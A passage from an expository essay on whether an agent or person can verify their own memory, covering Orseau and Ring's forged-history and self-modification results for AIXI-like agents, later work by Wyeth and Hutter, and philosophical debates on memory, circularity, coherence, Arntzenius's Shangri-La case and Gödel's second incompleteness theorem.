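Random choices help an agent in the third theorem but weaken the check in the first, a further problem that Orseau and Ring leave open. If an agent chooses uniformly at random, every sequence of actions is possible, so recomputing its choices can never prove a forgery. A less random agent might notice that its record contains too many unlikely actions, but a forger with a copy of its policy could generate a past with the usual mix of likely and unlikely actions.

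An agent with a secret key in trusted memory could get around this conflict by calculating each random-looking choice from the key, the step number and its record so far. The environment could not predict the choice, but the agent could recompute it later. If a forger changed an old observation and the agent had made 20 two-way choices since, the chance that all 20 recorded choices would still match the recomputed ones would be about one in a million. The most recent entries would have little protection, and the agent could choose this way without sacrificing performance only when the options were equally good.

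### When the code can change too

A companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), drops the assumption that the agent's code is safe. At each step the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what the agent becomes. The agent can no longer rely on the consistency check, because the environment can rewrite the part of the agent that performs it.

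No reward-seeking agent can do well everywhere under these conditions. For any agent, there is an environment that checks the agent's code and always gives that agent a reward of 0, but gives every other agent a reward of 1. In the final version of the theory, the environment also carries out all the agent's calculations, so the only free choice is the programmers' choice of the agent's initial code.

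Researchers disagree about how useful this theory is. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that it seems to cover every problem that arises when an agent is part of its environment, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. Orseau, in the MIRI interview, responded to such complaints by blaming the real world rather than the framework.

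Later researchers have mostly tried smaller changes to AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version that treats both its past actions and its observations as data to explain. They proved that some sequences of actions can prevent it from learning even a world in which each observation repeats the last action. No program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices ever would. A standard adjustment to the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world, whatever the actions.

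Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers an agent that also doubts whether it will control its future actions. Such doubt is sensible for a robot whose circuits might fail, but it can lead to poor choices. An agent that could easily swim to a better island may stay put because it isn't sure it would choose to swim after jumping in. Wyeth offered a theorem on when an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked it as broken.

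Wyeth also describes "hardened AIXI", which he developed with Hutter for cases such as a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation might flip bits and make the robot do something it had not chosen. At every step, this agent recalculates what it would have chosen in the past instead of relying on its record of actions. It can then treat any difference between its choices and what happened as a fact about the world, and learn to avoid a radioactive room, for example. But it recalculates those choices from its remembered observations, so if the environment has forged them, the agent will work out choices that fit the false past.

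## Can memories justify trust in memory?

Philosophers discussed the possibility of an entirely false past long before Orseau and Ring studied formal agents with forged histories. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that remembering happens entirely in the present. The world could therefore have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who seem to remember earlier years. Such a world would also contain worn shoes and yellowed newspapers, so nothing anyone found today could disprove the hypothesis. Baldwin (2001) describes it as the sceptical thesis about memory for which Russell is famous. Russell did not want anyone to believe it, but used it to show that a memory could exist without the remembered event.

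Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more ordinary doubt in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone who isn't sure when a train leaves tries to check by picturing a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein replies that justification means appealing to something independent, so the picture can't confirm the first memory unless the picture can be tested too. He compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline, as summarized in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. The traveller can still check the real timetable at the station, but nobody can check a memory by going back to look at the past.

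### The circle in a track record

An obvious way to defend memory is to point out how often it has been right. Suppose that Ruth argues as follows:

1. On Monday she seemed to remember that her keys were in the drawer, and they were.
2. On Tuesday she seemed to remember that the chemist closed at six, and it did.
3. Many other cases turned out the same way.
4. So her memory is usually right.

The first three premises are about the past, so to reach her conclusion Ruth has to remember both what she seemed to recall on each occasion and what she then found. A written tally doesn't remove the problem, because she must still remember that she made the marks and what they stand for. Even moving from the premises to the conclusion takes time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes Tyler Burge as saying that any reasoning in time must rely on memory.

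Sceptics can turn this into an argument against all knowledge from memory. Lemos (2009), in *Common Sense and Reliability I*, sets out a version that covers memory and perception. Its premises are that people know things from memory only if they know that their memory is reliable, that only a non-circular argument could satisfactorily show this, and that no such argument is available. The last premise is hard to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* includes memory among the sources whose reliability nobody can establish without relying on them at some point. Most replies therefore reject one of the other two premises.

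The sceptic has a similar difficulty, because showing that memory is often wrong requires a list of its failures, and that list also comes from memory. Don Locke concluded that calling memory unreliable is in a way self-defeating. This may stop a sceptic from proving that memory is unreliable, but it gives Ruth no evidence that she can rely on hers.

### Alston's defence of circular arguments

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, argues that an argument like Ruth's can succeed despite being circular. His main example is sense perception, but he considers it plausible that the same is true of memory. Ruth's argument is epistemically circular, because she has to rely on her memory in practice to accept its premises. An argument is logically circular, and therefore useless, if its conclusion is also one of its premises. Ruth's argument is not circular in this sense, because none of its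 premises states that memory is reliable.

Alston's defence depends on what it takes for a belief to be justified. Suppose a belief is justified if it rests on an apparent memory and there is no strong reason to reject it. Then Ruth is justified in believing her premises even if she has never considered whether her memory is reliable, and she can use them to support the conclusion that it is.

A sceptic might insist that Ruth first needs a justified belief that apparent memories are generally true. Alston replies that this demand never ends. If an apparent memory isn't enough without that belief, it is hard to see why the two together should be enough without a further belief that people who have both are generally right. At some point a condition has to be sufficient by itself, and he sees no reason why the apparent memory should not be.

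The argument still can't persuade someone who truly doubts memory, because that person would reject the premises. Ruth can justify any particular belief, but she can't justify everything at once. If she asks what justifies each premise, and then what justifies the principle behind it, she soon needs the reliability of memory as a premise, and her argument becomes logically circular. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope, when one can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

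Alston's defence also shows only that if the principle about apparent memories is true, Ruth has justified her trust in memory. Someone with a very unreliable memory could go through the same steps and feel just as satisfied.

### Ten out of ten

*Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses Jonathan Vogel's (2000) story about a driver named Roxanne, which shows how easily such reasoning can go wrong. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. Each day for ten days, the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. She then credits the gauge with a perfect record. But she has never checked the tank, and she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck on "full". Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

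Ruth could test her memory using only that memory. She remembers that the keys were in the drawer on Monday, infers that they were there, and counts this as a success. Her score will be 100% whether her memory is excellent or terrible, because she uses the same memory to form each belief and to check it.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone is justified in thinking it reliable. That includes Alston's theory. The alternative is no better, as Cohen (2010) explains for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. If people must be justified in believing that perception is reliable before it can justify their other beliefs, they seem unable to gain that justification, because the evidence for its reliability comes from perception. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes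 that Alston's position has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

Ruth's original track record is still better than Roxanne's, because Ruth opened the drawer and would have seen if the keys were missing. She must still remember the result, but she has a real chance of discovering that her memory is bad. Suppose she makes 20 checks and her memory is right in 12 of them, or 60%. If she later forgets half of her eight failures, she will remember 12 successes out of 16, or 75%. That figure is too high, but she can still tell from it that her memory makes many mistakes. She would get a perfect score only if she forgot every failure or remembered it as a success.

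### Trust without proof

One common reply to the sceptic is that people have a default entitlement to trust an apparent memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. They do not need to know that their memory is reliable before they can learn anything from it. John Pollock, for example, held that seeming to recollect something provides some justification for believing it. A person can lose this entitlement, perhaps by learning that their new medicine causes false memories. The entitlement also does not guarantee truth. Someone who came into existence five minutes ago, in Russell's imagined world, would be just as entitled to trust their memories, but nearly all of them would be false.

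According to the basic form of reliabilism, by contrast, a belief is justified if a highly reliable process produced it and the person has no reason to give it up. Whether Ruth's memories justify her beliefs then depends on how reliable her memory is, not on whether she can prove it. The person in Russell's world would have no justified beliefs about last year, although it would seem to them that they did.

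Reliabilists judge memory by its conditional reliability, which is how often it returns a true belief when a true belief went in. They don't expect it to improve the information it receives. If Ruth believes and remembers everything she reads in a gossip magazine, and 60% of it is true, only 60% of the beliefs she retains from it will be true, but the conditional reliability of her memory is 100%.

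Vogel used the story of Roxanne to object to reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, her beliefs about the tank meet the reliabilist's standard, and so, it seems, does her conclusion about the gauge. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, replies that the objection relies on too crude an understanding of "reliable". Even if he is right, reliabilism implies only that Ruth's memory beliefs are justified if her memory is reliable, and she still needs evidence to find out whether it is.

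### When two memories agree

Agreement between memories might provide that evidence. Suppose a train could leave at any of ten times. Ruth has two memory traces of the right one, a conversation with a clerk and an image of the timetable. Each trace is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the nine other times. If the traces are independent, both are right with probability 0.8², or 64%. They agree on a wrong time with probability 9 × (0.2/9)², or about 0.44%. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

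0.64 / (0.64 + 0.0044) ≈ 99.3%

But Ruth may have formed the image of the timetable from what the clerk told her. In that case the two traces always agree, whether or not they are right, so the second is like Wittgenstein's second copy of the newspaper, and the probability stays at 80%. Even a 10% chance that one trace is a copy of the other lowers the figure from 99.3% to 96.5%, which makes an error about five times as likely.

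In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis based a defence of memory on this kind of agreement. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) divides his defence into a negative and a positive thesis. The negative thesis is that agreement between independent items of evidence makes no difference unless each item has some credibility of its own. The table applies this to the train example and gives the probability that the agreed time is right.

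| Accuracy of each trace | One trace | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.3% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80%, all copies of one trace | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agreement between pure guesses provides no evidence, but memory traces that are only slightly more reliable than guesses can together provide strong evidence when they agree. Coherence can therefore only increase credibility that memories already have. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-composed novel, which may be far more coherent than reality and still untrue. Lewis's argument works only if memories have some initial credibility, which a default entitlement might provide.

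The positive thesis is that agreement between independent memories can make a conclusion probable enough to rely on. Olsson and Shogenji find that the strong connection Lewis needs depends on the Principle of Indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The train calculation similarly assumes that errors are spread evenly. If every error instead produced the same tempting answer, such as the departure time in last year's timetable, two wrong traces would always agree. The probability that two agreeing traces are correct would then be 0.64/0.68, or 94.1%.

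### What counts as coherence?

Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each one becomes more probable when the others are assumed to be true:

P(Aᵢ | all the other statements) > P(Aᵢ)

Olsson shows that a set can pass this test without fitting together. In his example, a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is an octogenarian and watches birds. All the students in the town like parties and nobody else does, and all the octogenarians watch birds and nobody else does. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, including 100 students and 100 octogenarians, and one person is both. Each statement is true of 10% of residents, but is certain given the other three. Yet only one student in a hundred is an octogenarian, so the two halves of the description hardly fit together.

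A person who had merged two holidays into one could have memories with the same structure. Memories of the beach and the hotel might support each other, and so might memories of the mountain and the cabin, even though the two pairs come from different years.

Olsson considers several ways to measure coherence, which can give conflicting results for the same set of statements. One divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. In the town of 1,000, this gives 1/199, or about 0.5%, which is close to complete incoherence. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. This gives 0.001/0.0001, or 10. Unrelated statements would score 1, so by this measure the set is coherent. Olsson doubts that people's intuitions are clear enough to establish a single correct measure. For someone testing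 a memory, it is more useful to ask how accurate each trace is and whether the traces are independent.

People can't easily judge from memory alone whether two memories are independent. Remembering is partly reconstruction, and what people hear after an event can change how they recall it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect when the later information is misleading. If Ruth and her brother both remember a red car at a wedding, she has to know whether they had already talked about it before she can treat their agreement as independent evidence, and she may have only her memory to rely on. A photograph from the day would be better evidence, because their conversation couldn't have changed the colour it shows.

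In Russell's imagined world, the photograph would have come into existence together with Ruth's memory of the car, so their agreement would not be evidence about the past. Ali Hasan offers one reason to trust memories anyway. If Ruth remembers leaving her keys in the drawer and then finds them there, the accuracy of her memory is a good explanation of what she sees. Russell's hypothesis has to assume that the world began with the keys and the memory in agreement, and make a similar assumption for every other match. These assumptions make it a worse explanation, but they don't prove it false.

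### Beliefs whose grounds are gone

Even people with good memories forget where they learned most of what they know. Suppose Ruth read in a medical textbook that grapefruit can interfere with some medicines, while Tom read it in a horoscope column. Years later, both still believe it, and neither remembers where they read it. Philosophers disagree about whether they are equally justified.

Gilbert Harman defended epistemic conservatism, the view that having a belief is itself some reason to keep it, as long as nothing counts against it. Matthew McGrath calls such beliefs "innocent until proven guilty". On this view, Ruth and Tom may both keep their beliefs about grapefruit.

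Alvin Goldman, a reliabilist, thinks that whether a belief is justified depends on its history. On his view, Ruth's belief was justified when she formed it and a reliable process has preserved it, so it is still justified. Tom's was never justified, and forgetting that it came from a horoscope doesn't make it justified. Alexander Jackson puts the point as "garbage in, garbage out".

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee hold that whether a person's beliefs are justified depends only on their present state of mind. If Ruth and Tom now have the same beliefs, apparent memories and general confidence in their own judgement, they are equally justified. Feldman adds that once a person has forgotten the reason for doubt, believing may be the most reasonable option left.

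Each position has an awkward consequence. Matthew Frise tests conservatism on an exact duplicate of a person, newly created by a demon. In its first moment the duplicate has no past beliefs, so under conservatism it has no reason to keep its current beliefs. A moment later it has such a reason, although nothing in its mind has changed.

Frise also describes a problem for views like Goldman's, on which memory preserves earlier justification. Suppose the textbook's publisher admits that the chapter on medicines was unreliable. Ruth hears the news but no longer connects that book with grapefruit. If her belief is still justified, it is justified by evidence she now knows to be bad. If it isn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that seems to her unrelated to grapefruit.

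If only the present matters, a belief from a horoscope deserves as much trust as one from a textbook. That may be reasonable advice for Ruth and Tom, since neither can act on a difference they can't detect. But anyone who knew both histories should trust Ruth's belief more. If Ruth and Tom had written down their sources, they could have made the same judgement themselves.

Time may also weaken a belief that began with good evidence. Michael Huemer argues that the passage of time brings new opportunities for error. If a true belief has a 99% chance of surviving each year unaltered, its chance of surviving 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

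### Two roads to Shangri-La

A memory can become weaker evidence even if nothing has happened to it. Frank Arntzenius showed this with a thought experiment, retold in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. A fair coin decides how a traveller will reach Shangri-La. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, but as she arrives, her memory of the sea is replaced with a memory of the mountains. She knows these rules in advance.

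Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain road, she can see where she is and is certain of heads. When she arrives, nobody interferes with her memory. Arntzenius argues that her confidence in heads should nevertheless fall to one half, because she would now remember the mountains whichever way she had come:

P(heads | memory of mountains) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for changing degrees of belief in response to new evidence. Under that rule, someone who is certain of something stays certain. The traveller has found no evidence against heads. Seeing the mountains had ruled out tails, but now she only remembers them, and the memory can't rule out tails.

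The result depends on how likely the replacement is. Let r be the chance that a traveller who came by sea arrives with a false memory of the mountains. With a fair coin,

P(heads | memory of mountains) = 1 / (1 + r)

If r is 100%, the answer is 50%. It rises to about 91% if r is 10%, and to 99% if r is 1%. A remote possibility of replacement therefore reduces confidence only slightly, which helps to explain why people can be confident in ordinary memories. But people rely on memory to estimate how often false memories occur, so the estimate is circular in the same way as a track record. Arntzenius's traveller avoids this only because in the story she can trust her memory of the rules.

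*person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the beliefs of one's past self like any other source of information. That fits Arntzenius's answer. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the case to argue that a person's evidence depends on more than their present state. Facts about the past can remain part of it, and people can reason from those facts without first inferring them from how things currently seem. On this view, a traveller who saw the mountains might have evidence that a traveller who came by sea lacks, even if the two feel exactly alike.

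If 1,000 travellers make the journey, about 500 will come by sea, but all 1,000 will remember the mountains. If they are all certain of that memory, about half will be certain of something false. Arntzenius's 50% is therefore the safer rule for new arrivals. Weatherson may still be right about what counts as evidence, but a traveller who has the better evidence can't tell that she has it. A ticket stamped in the mountains would show which route she took, if nobody in Shangri-La could forge one.

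### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a limit on proofs of consistency. This limit is narrower than a proof that no system can check itself. A theory here is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by logic, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the version given by *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can identify its axioms.

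A theory of arithmetic can express a claim about its own consistency because numbers can serve as codes for proofs. For a theory T, the statement Con(T) means that no number is the code of a proof in T of a contradiction. Gödel also constructed a statement G that is true exactly when T does not prove it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T is consistent, T does not prove G.
2. T is strong enough to reproduce the reasoning behind step 1, so T proves "if Con(T), then G".
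3. If T also proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G.
4. By step 1, a consistent T cannot do this, so it does not prove Con(T).

Detlefsen (1998, *Gödel's theorems*) writes that the second step, in which T has to contain a formal version of the argument about itself, is essential to the proof. Pianigiani (2025, *Second incompleteness theorem*) writes that Gödel's 1931 article gave only a sketch.

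The result also depends on how one expresses consistency. For ordinary arithmetic, one can describe the axioms as "those on the list, stopping before any that would lead to a contradiction". If arithmetic is consistent, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms, and arithmetic can prove that the axioms so described are consistent. But the proof gives no assurance that the usual axioms are consistent, because it would work even if a contradiction had cut the list short.

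A proof of Con(T) within T would not reassure a doubter anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, but anyone who doubts arithmetic is likely to doubt set theory as well. Similarly, in Alston's case, a circular argument can't persuade someone who distrusts the source.

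The resemblance doesn't extend to whether records are intact, because altered records can still be consistent. If Ruth's diary gives the time of a train as 8:15 on every page and a forger changes every entry to 8:45, the diary is still consistent. Similarly, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent produces a system that is also consistent. A proof of consistency would therefore not show that the records were true or unaltered.

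Gödel's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a finite set of records. Ruth can still compare her diary, page by page, with a photocopy that the forger couldn't reach.
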